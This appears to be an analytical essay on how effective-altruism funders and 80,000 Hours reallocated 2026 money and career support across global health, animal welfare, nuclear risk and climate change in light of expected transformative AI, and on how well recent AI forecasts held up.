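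Rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason for the increase. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less charity, so a funder with a fixed budget for global health should spend it while the need is greatest. Shorter timelines and a higher chance of transformative AI both strengthen this argument. Berger and Reid, who led the decision at Coefficient, disagree about timelines and don't say how much of the increase is due to AI.

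The third reason was that Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to give faster. In November, Reid attributed the new commitments primarily to this wish, and gave the expected money and the need to build capacity as reasons for agreeing with the couple. Reid called the reasoning largely the same as in July, but no longer listed AI progress. AI progress may still have influenced the donors, but it would be a mistake to describe the whole increase as a response to short timelines.

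### A two-year example

Suppose that each year the best health programmes can use $100 million at $4,000 per life saved, the next best can use another $100 million at $5,000, and the third best can use another $100 million at $8,000. A donor has $200 million to spend over two years, and other donors may add $200 million in the second year.

| Donor's plan | Lives saved if the others arrive | Lives saved if they don't |
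|---|---|---|
| $100 million each year | 82,500 | 50,000 |
| $200 million in the first year | 90,000 | 45,000 |

If the other donors arrive, they can pay for the two cheaper groups of programmes in the second year. Any money the first donor has kept back must then go to the group that costs $8,000 per life saved, where $100 million saves 12,500 lives instead of the 20,000 it would have saved in the first year. If no other donors arrive, a donor who spent everything early has nothing left for the cheapest programmes in the second year, and saves 5,000 fewer lives than by waiting. In this example, spending early saves more lives on average if the chance that other donors arrive is above 40%.

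The same calculation can include AI. Suppose no other donors are coming, but AI might make the world rich enough by the second year that these programmes no longer need charity. The donor can save 20,000 more lives now with the second $100 million, or 25,000 next year if the need is still there. Spending now is better if there is more than a 20% chance that the need will disappear by then. Few people would put the chance that high for a single year, but it is much more plausible over a ten-year budget.

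The example leaves out the time charities need to grow. That time is a reason to start early, but it also limits how much money they can use well in the first year.

### Will the money come?

Coefficient called the $1 billion a "one-off surge" and warned that the future money might never appear. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes that money as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share of them that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that philanthropy that will go to global health and wellbeing. If each number were half what Coefficient expects, the total would be an eighth of the expected amount. Coefficient thinks the total is as likely to be far larger than it expects as to be small or zero.

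Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The Economist that global health was becoming a focus for the company, according to *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026), an article on the website International Health Policies. The article predicts that the founders' own giving will go in a similar direction. But at least one recent forecast of giving was too high. In April 2023, GiveWell expected to raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Coefficient, but it raised $307 million.

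The surge has already lasted longer than "one-off" implies. If GiveWell spends the malaria money evenly, Coefficient will provide $2.5 billion in 2027 and $1 billion in 2028. The drop in 2028 could be hard on charities that have expanded, unless other donors have arrived by then. GiveWell has faced a cut from a large funder before, when Open Philanthropy reduced its support after 2022. Coefficient wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself, but for now its commitments make GiveWell more dependent on it.

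### How the funding bars fell

Both organizations lowered their funding bars in 2026, but they use different units, which makes the changes hard to compare.

Coefficient's bar of 1,000x means that each dollar it spends must do 1,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It values a year of healthy life at $100,000 on this scale, so a health grant meets the bar if it provides a healthy year for $100 ($100,000 ÷ 1,000). In July, Coefficient lowered the bar from about 2,000x, or $50 per healthy year, so it will now pay twice as much for the same benefit, as it did in 2022–23.

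GiveWell compares programmes with giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. It counts only what they can buy with the money, not other benefits such as better health. A bar of 6x means a programme must do at least six times as much good per dollar as the cash. The bar was 8x until early 2026. GiveWell (2026) says it lowers the bar when it expects more money and may raise it when it expects less. It thinks the latest cut may lead to about $90 million of extra grants in 2026. That is less than a tenth of the total it expects, so most of its growth comes from finding more and larger projects above the bar.

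Coefficient estimated in December 2025 that 9x in GiveWell's units was about 2,000x in its own. One GiveWell unit is therefore worth about 222 of Coefficient's, and the bars can be put on a single scale:

| Bar | Coefficient's units | GiveWell's units | Cost of a healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, before July 2026 | 2,000x | 9x | $50 |
| GiveWell, before the cut | about 1,780x | 8x | about $56 |
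| GiveWell, after the cut | about 1,330x | 6x | about $75 |
| Coefficient, from July 2026 | 1,000x | 4.5x | $100 |

This comparison is the main reason Coefficient gave so much of its new money to GiveWell. After both cuts, the weakest grants GiveWell would make still looked about a third better than the weakest Coefficient would make elsewhere in global health and wellbeing. Moving money from those Coefficient grants to GiveWell's would do more good with the same amount, until the two bars met. Coefficient expects its $1 billion to bring them closer. If GiveWell doesn't change its bar, Coefficient may raise its own or send GiveWell more money.

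As in 2022, GiveWell's support is especially sensitive to changes in Coefficient's bar, because so many of its opportunities lie close to it.

The conversion between the two scales is much less certain than it looks in the table. In 2025 GiveWell and Coefficient compared their estimates for a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient's estimates were 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for the grants GiveWell had made, and about three times as high for its own. Many of Coefficient's grants pay for policy work or research that might achieve a great deal or nothing.

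Coefficient gave equal weight to both teams, and raised the adjustment it makes in GiveWell's favour from 1.18 to 1.6. It also values health 25% more highly than GiveWell does, relative to income, and had learned that health made up about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, when it had assumed 50%. The combined effect is

(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1.19 ÷ 1.125) ≈ 1.44

so GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% better than before. On the old conversion, 1,000x would be about 6.5x, and GiveWell's bar of 6x would be slightly lower than Coefficient's. The comparison would then have given no reason to send GiveWell more. Coefficient warns against taking such estimates literally, and GiveWell relies on them less than Coefficient does.

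Choosing GiveWell has practical advantages too. Its charities mostly deliver health programmes, which can grow faster than advocacy or scientific research, and Coefficient can give the money without hiring many more staff. It is also easier to tell whether a vaccination campaign has worked than whether a policy grant has.

### Cuts to government aid

The surge came soon after governments cut foreign aid, but Coefficient doesn't list the cuts among its reasons for spending faster. The cuts probably had an indirect effect, by leaving more good programmes without money. GiveWell says the cuts have affected most of the programmes it supports in some way.

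Total aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2026), and by 2030 health aid is likely to be more than 25% below its 2024 level. Philanthropists cannot replace the lost funding, because the US cuts alone were roughly $40 billion a year, about 40 times what Coefficient committed to GiveWell for 2026.

Direct responses from EA organizations were much smaller than the surge. GiveWell had made 98 grants by late November 2025, and 23 of them, worth about $39 million, addressed urgent needs caused by the cuts (GiveWell, 2025). By GiveWell's count, that total reached nearly $50 million by the end of the year, about 12% of its grants. It spent around $50 million more in the first half of 2026, including on family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, ran an emergency fund with the charity The Life You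 Can Save. The fund raised and granted over $12 million in six months, according to Founders Pledge's *From Rapid Response to Lasting Impact*.

Coefficient's main response is the $165 million Health Aid Transition Fund, which it launched in September 2026 with money from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor. The fund will recommend at least $130 million in grants over three years. Governments have to decide which donor-funded services to keep, and the fund will mostly pay for advice on which services save the most lives for the money, who can take over from foreign contractors, and how to get more of a health budget to clinics. It can also pay for services directly, for example where that would release government aid that would otherwise go unspent.

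Money spent on good advice could do more than the same money spent on medicine, because advice affects how governments use their own much larger budgets. But advice works more slowly, its effects are harder to measure, and it loses much of its value on very short timelines. The same is true of the Strep A Vaccine Fund, which Coefficient Giving (2026) launched in May with just over $140 million towards a goal of $200 million. The fund aims to deliver vaccines several years sooner against a disease that kills more than 600,000 people a year. Coefficient is spending faster on global health, but much of that spending still makes the most sense if ordinary life continues for a while.

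### Preparing for transformative AI

Coefficient acknowledges that most of its work on health, science and economic growth doesn't focus on the possibility of transformative AI. To start filling that gap, it invited proposals in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* and expected to give $10–30 million, or 1–3% of what it promised GiveWell for the same year. The call excludes catastrophic risks, which Coefficient handles separately, and projects that simply use AI as a tool in clinics or schools.

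It describes several possible futures, each of which would change what a health funder should do:

- AI might compress decades of medical research into a few years. Regulators and health services would then hold up progress more than scientists would, and new treatments might be slow to reach poor people.
- AI might speed up drug design but do little for clinical trials or manufacturing. Poor countries would benefit from building trial sites and training regulators now, because both take years.
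- AI might make economies grow so fast that ending poverty becomes affordable. Someone would still have to persuade rich countries to share the gains and find a way to distribute them.
- AI might do the call-centre and software jobs that have helped poor countries grow, while factories move back to rich ones. Poor countries would then collect less tax and have less to spend on health.

The last possibility conflicts with Coefficient's argument for spending sooner, which assumes that AI will reduce the need for charity. If AI makes rich countries richer and poor countries poorer, the need will grow, and a dollar saved until then could do more good than a dollar spent today. The case for saving would be weaker if the people who held much of the new wealth gave it to the global poor. Coefficient doesn't say how likely it thinks each future is.

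Most of the suggested projects are early steps. For under $100,000, a researcher might study how cost-effectiveness estimates should change if AI is transformative, perhaps by giving health a different weight relative to income. Larger grants could fund work to help governments design taxes that depend less on wages, or a new organization to plan how poor countries will get medicines that AI discovers. The results could eventually affect how Coefficient spends much larger sums, but it made the $1 billion commitment before the call closed in August.

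### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Some people in EA thought the July commitment was a mistake because they expected money to achieve more over the next ten years in AI safety, biosecurity or the defence of American democracy. Others usually reply that Coefficient is increasing its budgets in every area, so global health isn't taking money from the others. AI safety and biosecurity are also short of people to run projects, so it is hard to spend another billion dollars well in those areas this year.

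That reply is reasonable for 2026 but less convincing over a longer period, because Coefficient could save the money until there were more good AI projects to fund. But if timelines are as short as many of its staff think, there may be little time to wait, and the prospect of new donors interested in AI also makes saving for those projects less attractive.

The funding bars compare grants within global health and wellbeing, so they can't be used to choose between that work and reducing catastrophic risk. That choice depends on how much weight to give future generations and how far to trust speculative estimates. Coefficient has long divided its money among causes favoured by different sets of values and beliefs, a practice called worldview diversification. Berger and Reid, the two people who explained the decision, don't entirely agree on why GiveWell deserves the money. Berger sees its relatively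 safe, well-tested grants as a modest extra form of diversification, while Reid thinks the comparison of bars already captures the benefit.

The commitment also makes each further donation to GiveWell somewhat less valuable. Coefficient accepts that it is partly rational for some donors to respond by giving elsewhere, but thinks they could easily overreact. Six times the value of cash is still a very good return, and GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it thinks their money would do more good somewhere else.

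### Does growth hide a smaller share of attention and talent?

Critics on the other side worry that global health can receive more money every year and still become less important to EA. Coefficient's funding figures don't clearly support this. Coefficient had planned for GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10% of its 2026 giving. The $1 billion commitment would be close to half of everything it had announced for the year, but the $373 million it had granted by the end of November was only about 19% of the $2 billion it was on track to give. About 70% of its funding through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing, a category that also included farm animals. Global health's share has therefore fallen over the longer run, and whether it recovered in 2026 depends on how quickly GiveWell can use the commitment.

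The objection is stronger when applied to attention, since 80,000 Hours now does little to help experienced people find work in global health. This does not show that global health organizations have found it harder to hire.

GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 in the two years to July 2026, and GiveWell (2026) put it at 85 by September. GiveWell says its malaria team is the largest, with 15 people. It explained in *How GiveWell's research is evolving* that before this expansion it had repeatedly passed up promising grants because it had nobody to investigate them. It planned to recruit mainly people with experience or academic training in global health and development, who are less likely to rely on an EA job board to find work.

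If GiveWell's researchers direct $1 billion a year, each will be responsible for about $12 million. The equivalent figure for AI safety grantmakers was $17–33 million. The jobs aren't identical, but global health doesn't seem to be shorter of people to choose grants than AI safety.

Coefficient has also recruited from outside EA, hiring Amanda Glassman in September 2026 to lead its policy work on global health and development. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Work on Global Health* (2026) describes a career spent mostly at the Inter-American Development Bank and the Center for Global Development. It is a good sign that an established specialist wanted the job, although one senior appointment is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

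Leaders for new projects may be harder to find. Coefficient thinks a big question for the coming years will be whether there are enough concrete plans, and enough people able to carry them out, to use the new money well. It is offering to pay for new funds, each with a single manager and focused on one problem. According to Budiman, it expects to make at least ten grants of $200,000 to $10 million for people to develop an idea, and at least three of $10 million or more for funds that are ready to operate. It wants each fund to be able to use over $100 million from other donors. People who can run a fund that large are usually well into their careers, so 80,000 Hours' job board would be little help to them.

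Charities that deliver health programmes have published more about how much money they could use than about their hiring. In *Closing the malaria gap* (2026), the Against Malaria Foundation says it could use $4–5 billion in new funding over six years, or about $670–830 million a year. It has raised $1.14 billion in its entire history. The charity has an obvious interest in giving a high figure, but it mainly buys nets and works with partners who distribute them, so it can probably grow with fewer new staff than a charity that runs clinics.

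80,000 Hours hopes that people who take the junior jobs it still lists will later work on AI. If many of them do, in a few years charities could have plenty of money but too few experienced managers.

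## What happened to animal welfare, nuclear risk and climate change?

Five months before 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI, its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) put factory farming among the world's top problems, roughly level with nuclear war, and moved climate change down beside global health. In July 2026 its job board stopped listing experienced roles in climate change and, despite factory farming's high ranking, in animal welfare. It kept nuclear roles, which 80,000 Hours links to AI.

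### Money for farm animals

80,000 Hours estimated in 2024 that people slaughter around 75 billion chickens and 100 billion farmed fish a year and spend only about $410 million a year on the problem. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024*, a narrower count, found that 211 advocacy organizations spent $259.6 million a year, about 30% more than in 2021.

EA grantmakers don't seem to have driven the later part of that growth. A commenter on the 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that recorded EA grants for animals fell by 23% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13% for long-term risks and 9% for global health. This steeper decline came before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. The commenter thought the 2025 figures couldn't show a trend because they depended too much on when funders report their grants.

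Recent funding for farm animals is hard to determine because Coefficient Giving combines it with other work. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that the funder approved over $400 million in 2025 for people and farm animals together. Farm animals were one of eight funds it described, so the total gives little indication of their share. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was increasing its giving across its portfolio. One sum it has specified is about $7 million for technology that reduces the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter. It estimates that only 0.5% of farmed fish are reliably stunned before slaughter.

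Smaller funds grew at different rates. The EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025) expected to grant over $6 million in 2025, significantly more than the year before. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026) reports a payment of $1.9 million in February 2026, the fund's second largest ever but only $60,000 more than the payment a year earlier. Much of the field's money comes from other large donors. Farmed Animal Funders, a network of more than 50 foundations and individuals who each give at least $250,000 a year, has estimated that its members supply roughly 75% of philanthropy in the field.

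Some career support moved to other organizations. According to Longterm Wiki's *Animal Advocacy Careers*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million over three years for the organization of that name in February 2025. The grant came a month before 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, so it was probably not a response to that change. Coefficient also paid the organization to run a policy fellowship, which helped people get traineeships at the European Commission.

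### New work on AI and animals

AI could help both animal advocates and the meat industry. Campaigners could use predictive models to decide which companies to approach and what to ask for, while producers could use AI to raise animals more cheaply. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* suggests that advocacy groups and alternative protein start-ups might adapt faster than farms, which have expensive buildings that are hard to change. But meat companies have much more money to spend on AI, so it's unclear who would benefit first.

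Cheap cultivated meat is the most hopeful possibility. Like Conrad, Jamie Harris, a longtime animal advocate, thinks regulation could hold it back even if AI speeds up the research, and adds that a health scare might put people off eating it. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris (2025) quotes Benjamin Hilton's suggestion that advocates work now to prevent an EU-wide ban and ensure the meat can meet religious dietary rules. More speculatively, they could campaign for laws against factory farms on other planets.

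Other projects try to change AI systems themselves. Compassion in Machine Learning creates synthetic training data meant to make models more sympathetic to animals, and Sentient Futures is working on tests of how models treat animals' interests. Harris supports this kind of work but warns that it could alienate AI researchers, or produce models so insistently pro-animal that the public turns against them. A model's values may also matter less than its owner's instructions, since a chatbot trained to recommend vegetarian recipes could still help a farm fit more chickens into a shed.

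80,000 Hours can still list senior jobs on AI and animals because it counts them as AI-related. An experienced advocate can find a listing there for work on how AI will affect chickens, but no longer one for persuading supermarkets to buy from better farms. It is unclear how much money supports the newer jobs.

### Should advocates change their plans?

Harris argues that advocates who think transformative AI might arrive by about 2030 shouldn't carry on as before. They could try to shape what AI does to animals, save money and build skills for later, or move to AI safety or the welfare of AI systems. Or they could choose only projects that produce results quickly and ignore any benefits after AI arrives. Harris's example is the Shrimp Welfare Project's work with farmers on more humane slaughter.

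Many familiar projects are slower than they look. Corporate campaigns can take three to five years to make a difference. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* points out that even a successful campaign against eating beef would take time to reduce the number of cattle, because American beef cattle are usually slaughtered at 18 to 22 months. American farmers have therefore already bred most of the cattle they will send to slaughter over the next year and a half.

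The main successes that Coefficient Giving reports for 2025 are promises to improve chicken welfare that may take effect only a few years before transformative AI arrives. LDC, France's largest chicken producer, promised better welfare for its two leading brands by 2028, and the German retailer Edeka made a similar promise for its own-brand chicken by the end of 2030. Companies have kept 92% of the cage-free egg promises that were due by 2024, so these commitments are probably worth having. But 80,000 Hours finds it quite plausible that transformative AI will arrive by mid-2031, only months after Edeka's deadline. The number of chickens the promises will cover is also uncertain. The group that campaigned for LDC's promise estimates that it will cover up to 400 million a year, while Coefficient estimates 165 million for both promises together.

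Harris is nevertheless least enthusiastic about switching to quick projects. Harris thinks ending factory farming before transformative AI arrives would matter far more in the long run than reducing suffering for a few years. Hilton and Kevin Xia also suggested patience, but because AI may make advocacy more cost-effective later by making people richer and alternatives to meat cheaper. They thought advocates should therefore recruit and build capacity now. Harris wasn't sure, because advocates may have most influence over what follows in the years before AI arrives.

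Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, who had defended work outside AI a month earlier, are less willing than Harris to discount existing projects. Harris partly agrees with them, accepting that an organization unusually well placed to help on longer timelines might reasonably keep its plans, but doubts that many advocates who expect AI soon are in that position.

*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* describes planning for a "normal(ish)" world as a bet on longer timelines, or on AI changing the world less than expected. Planning for a transformed world carries a different risk, because a strategy might turn out to be irrelevant or even harmful. Animal advocates might also have little influence over a very strange future, which is a reason to concentrate on futures in which their present methods still work.

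Slow projects are risky even without AI. Suppose a plan to help wild animals needs four conditions to hold for 15 years, such as steady funding and a stable government, and each has a 2% chance of failing every year. The chance that all four last is 0.98^60, or about 30%. To beat a quick project that is certain to work, the plan would have to do about 3.4 times as much good if it succeeded. If there is also a 50% chance that AI derails the plan, it would have to do about 6.7 times as much. That is a large increase, but some slow projects would still meet the requirement.

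### Nuclear risk

80,000 Hours still supports careers in nuclear risk, but there is little money to fund them. It lists nuclear roles because AI could weaken strategic stability, the situation in which no nuclear power expects to gain by striking first. For example, if AI made it easy to find a country's hidden missiles or submarines, that country might fear losing them and be tempted to strike first.

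Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and has close ties to EA, gives a similar reason for its grants. The first priority of its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* is the effect of new military technology, particularly AI, on deterrence. The fund's next priority would be urgent even without AI, because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, has expired and nobody is negotiating a successor.

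Donors began leaving nuclear security long before EA turned to AI. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and only 25 in 1994. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest remaining funders, announced that it would leave because its goals for eliminating weapons-usable nuclear material by 2025 were no longer realistic. Its final grants totaled $30 million. According to the foundation's evaluation, MacArthur left at a sensitive moment, though many of the field's core organizations had made progress on their finances.

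*What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, lists totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. The 2021 figure may be too low because of late reporting, but most of the fall came before MacArthur's announcement.

Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of work on nuclear risk. In January 2026 it announced 20 grants worth $8.2 million, according to *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). It also leads a consortium that started in April 2025 with $10.2 million to spend over two years. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) names Longview, Founders Pledge and the peacebuilding organization PAX sapiens as the other backers.

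EA-linked donors supported most of the consortium's first 12 grants. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists Longview as a funder of 10 and Founders Pledge as a funder of another, but doesn't show how much each paid. None of the 12 project titles mentions AI. Three concern weapons or escalation in space, and most of the others deal with older problems such as deterrence, crisis communication and China's arsenal. The link to AI may help attract donors, but much of their money still pays for traditional nuclear work.

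It isn't clear whether EA funding for nuclear risk has grown overall. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports contributions of $10.8 million in 2025, up 277%, which implies about $2.9 million the year before, but that money also pays for work on AI and biosecurity. The nuclear grants include $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war and $250,000 towards talks between American, Russian and Chinese experts. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another EA-linked grantmaker, gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity. That left at most 7% for everything else, including nuclear risk.

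The consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications. Longview says the promising ones asked for more than $68 million, over 12 times the $5.4 million awarded. In AI safety, by contrast, the largest funder struggles to find enough people to run good projects. Someone who enters the nuclear field on 80,000 Hours' advice may therefore find it harder to get paid. Carnegie Corporation of New York has given the field just over $160 million in four decades, before adjusting for inflation, which is about what Coefficient committed to a single AI safety organization in 2026.

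### Climate change

Climate change ranked low in EA well before timelines shortened. In *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* (2019), a listener to 80,000 Hours' podcast complained that it gave the subject too little coverage. According to the EA Forum's topic page on *Climate change*, 80,000 Hours once called extreme climate risks a "second-highest priority area", below its four main priorities.

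Part of the reason is EA's concern with extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* considers a scenario in which people burn every recoverable fossil fuel and clouds that cool the planet break up, which is worse than any standard projection. Warming might then reach 13°C. That would be an unprecedented humanitarian disaster, but enough land would stay habitable for civilization to survive. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change could still contribute to extinction by making wars or pandemics more likely. Even counting these effects, it judges climate change to be less than a tenth as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war or pandemics.

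The climate outlook had also improved. Projected warming by 2100 fell from about 3.9°C under the policies in place in 2014 to about 2.7°C under those in place a decade later. One model that 80,000 Hours cites projects 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with 4.1°C of warming, but 9 million with 2.4°C. This made climate change roughly comparable to the major problems in global health.

The main argument against prioritizing climate change was that it was less neglected than other causes. The world was spending about $1.27 trillion a year on it, over 3,000 times as much as on fighting factory farming. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to existing spending, climate change would have to be 3,000 times as large a problem, or as easy to solve, for a typical extra dollar to do as much good as one spent fighting factory farming.

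Spending isn't a perfect guide to what remains undone, and the UN's climate panel has called for three to six times as much. Donors can also fund neglected parts of the field. Founders Pledge's *Reducing climate damage* describes such grants, including $22.8 million to build up conservative climate groups in the US so that progress no longer depends on one party. It was the largest grant Founders Pledge had ever made to one of its recommended causes.

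Founders Pledge's Climate Fund received $55 million and granted $38.8 million in 2025, and plans to grant at least $40 million in 2026. The fund received about five times as much as Founders Pledge's whole programme on catastrophic risks, which includes AI. Founders Pledge explains its climate strategy by pointing to political changes in the US and Europe, and doesn't use AI to justify it.

Shorter AI timelines did lead 80,000 Hours to cut its career support for climate change. When it lowered climate change's rank in 2024, it promised to keep listing climate jobs, but it dropped the roles for experienced people less than two years later. It now recommends three other job boards. Probably Good is the main one for climate jobs, since Animal Advocacy Careers covers only animals and the EA Opportunity Board concentrates on EA organizations.

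### How the three compare

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) roughly estimates that 50% of EA-related donations go to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. Coefficient and GiveWell direct about 80% of the money, so the shares mostly reflect their choices.

| | Animal welfare | Nuclear risk | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
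| Experienced roles on 80,000 Hours' job board | Only those related to AI | Still listed | No longer listed |
| Effect of a link to AI | A new field of work, with unclear funding | Kept its job listings and a place in Longview's priorities | Little sign of one |
| Share of EA-related donations | About 10% | Not separated from other catastrophic risks | About 5% |
| Most important missing figure | Coefficient's farm animal total | Total philanthropic funding since 2021 | Climate giving by EA donors outside Founders Pledge |

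The share for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024. AI grants probably account for most of that increase, though some may have gone to nuclear risk. Coefficient's AI grants grew by $183 million in 2025, many times the size of the whole nuclear consortium.

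## Does the concentration rest too heavily on uncertain forecasts?

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing jobs for experienced candidates in three fields because it expected transformative AI soon and thought progress was very unlikely to level off first. Critics inside EA doubt that anyone knows enough to justify so narrow a focus. Some distrust the forecasts. Others think the choice of cause depends mainly on ethical questions that can't be resolved by forecasting, or want 80,000 Hours to say what would make it change course.

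### Predictions of upheaval often fail

*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a short EA Forum post from February 2025, asked people in every cause to assume that AI would probably reshape the world within 10 to 15 years, and to check whether their projects would survive the change. It did not ask everyone to work on AI safety. One commenter agreed that people in global health and animal welfare should think about this more, but objected to how certain the post seemed.

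The commenter drew partly on history, arguing that clever people have often predicted upheaval from reasonable-sounding assumptions and been wrong, as Paul Ehrlich was in *The Population Bomb*. Worries about AGI began among transhumanists, who had earlier been alarmed by "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that would consume everything. The commenter added that investors, who have a strong incentive to be right about the economy, were not betting on an imminent transformation.

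The commenter also worried that EA, as a close community, could hype itself up, because believing that one is living through the end of an era is exciting and frightening. Doubting short timelines might also have become low-status in EA and a risk to a person's reputation or funding. If so, doubters will tend to keep quiet, and an apparent consensus is weaker evidence than it looks.

The post's author replied that these points relied mostly on base rates and social dynamics, whereas many people had changed their minds because of visible trends in AI capabilities and investment. This is a good reply to the historical argument. The failure rate of past predictions is a sensible starting point for someone with no other evidence, but we also have measurements of AI progress. The commenter answered that the trends made large gains in office productivity plausible, but that a rapid transformation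 of the whole economy remained speculative.

The argument from investors has since weakened, because they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026. But they might pay that much for a very profitable company even if the world otherwise changed little.

The worry about hype is harder to test. Wiblin describes timelines in EA lengthening in late 2025 before shortening again, which is mildly reassuring, because people who were only talking themselves into urgency should have kept shortening theirs. But 80,000 Hours kept its strategy when it changed its published date in that period, so longer timelines affected its actions less than shorter ones had.

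### How accurate were recent forecasts?

The best evidence against the charge of hype comes from comparing forecasts with results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts came closer, but their forecasts were still too low. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

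| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
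| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd gives two main reasons for having underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged how steady progress shows up in test scores. If scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12% next.

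"Almost everyone" is a little strong, because the median forecasts in a different survey were mostly close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines that survey. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

AI 2027, the boldest well-known scenario, meanwhile predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026,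 and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

So in this period people close to AI made better forecasts than people further from it, the opposite of what the worry about hype would suggest. After 80,000 Hours' announcement, one critic cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, as evidence that AI was unlikely to transform the world soon. Todd's results support 80,000 Hours' reply that the tournament was out of date because Metaculus forecasters, who in March 2022 expected AGI in 2056–2058, had since moved to 2030.

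One critic pointed out that a system could meet the criteria of Metaculus's AGI question without being able to work on a task for days or learn new tasks as quickly as a person. The chief executive of 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI and said the organization had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

### What the track record leaves untested

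Todd's comparison leaves out the arrival of AGI, because nobody can score a forecast for 2030 in 2026. Several of the mistakes it lists also share one cause. Progress followed the faster of two trends, so anyone who expected the slower one would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together. Those misses amount to one error about a single 18-month period, and the trend could still change.

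The last row of the table comes closest to what "transformative" means, and the cautious majority was right about it. The economic effects may still come, a few years behind the capabilities. Or perhaps test scores and revenue can rise for a long time without changing the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The forecasts scored so far don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Forecasts also become harder to score as they get closer to questions people care about. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed a prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, progress seemed to have proved the prediction wrong, but a closer look made this less clear. Arguments over whether a forecast of "AGI" has come true will probably be worse.

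Faster progress is also weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. The 80,000 Hours strategy depends on advanced AI being near, dangerous and possible to influence, and Todd's scores bear only on whether it is near. The commenter zdgroff, who works on AI full time, wrote below the 80,000 Hours announcement that timelines had shortened, but that it wasn't obvious whether the case for AGI as an existential risk had become stronger or weaker. Someone could accept every figure in the table and still expect companies to keep their systems under control, or doubt that more safety researchers would help.

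### Does uncertainty about ethics favour spreading out?

Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much to focus on AI. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive in 2031 with a 10% chance of catastrophe, they would still have to decide how much future generations count, how to weigh the welfare of chickens against that of people, and whether to prefer a small chance of an enormous benefit to a near-certain smaller one.

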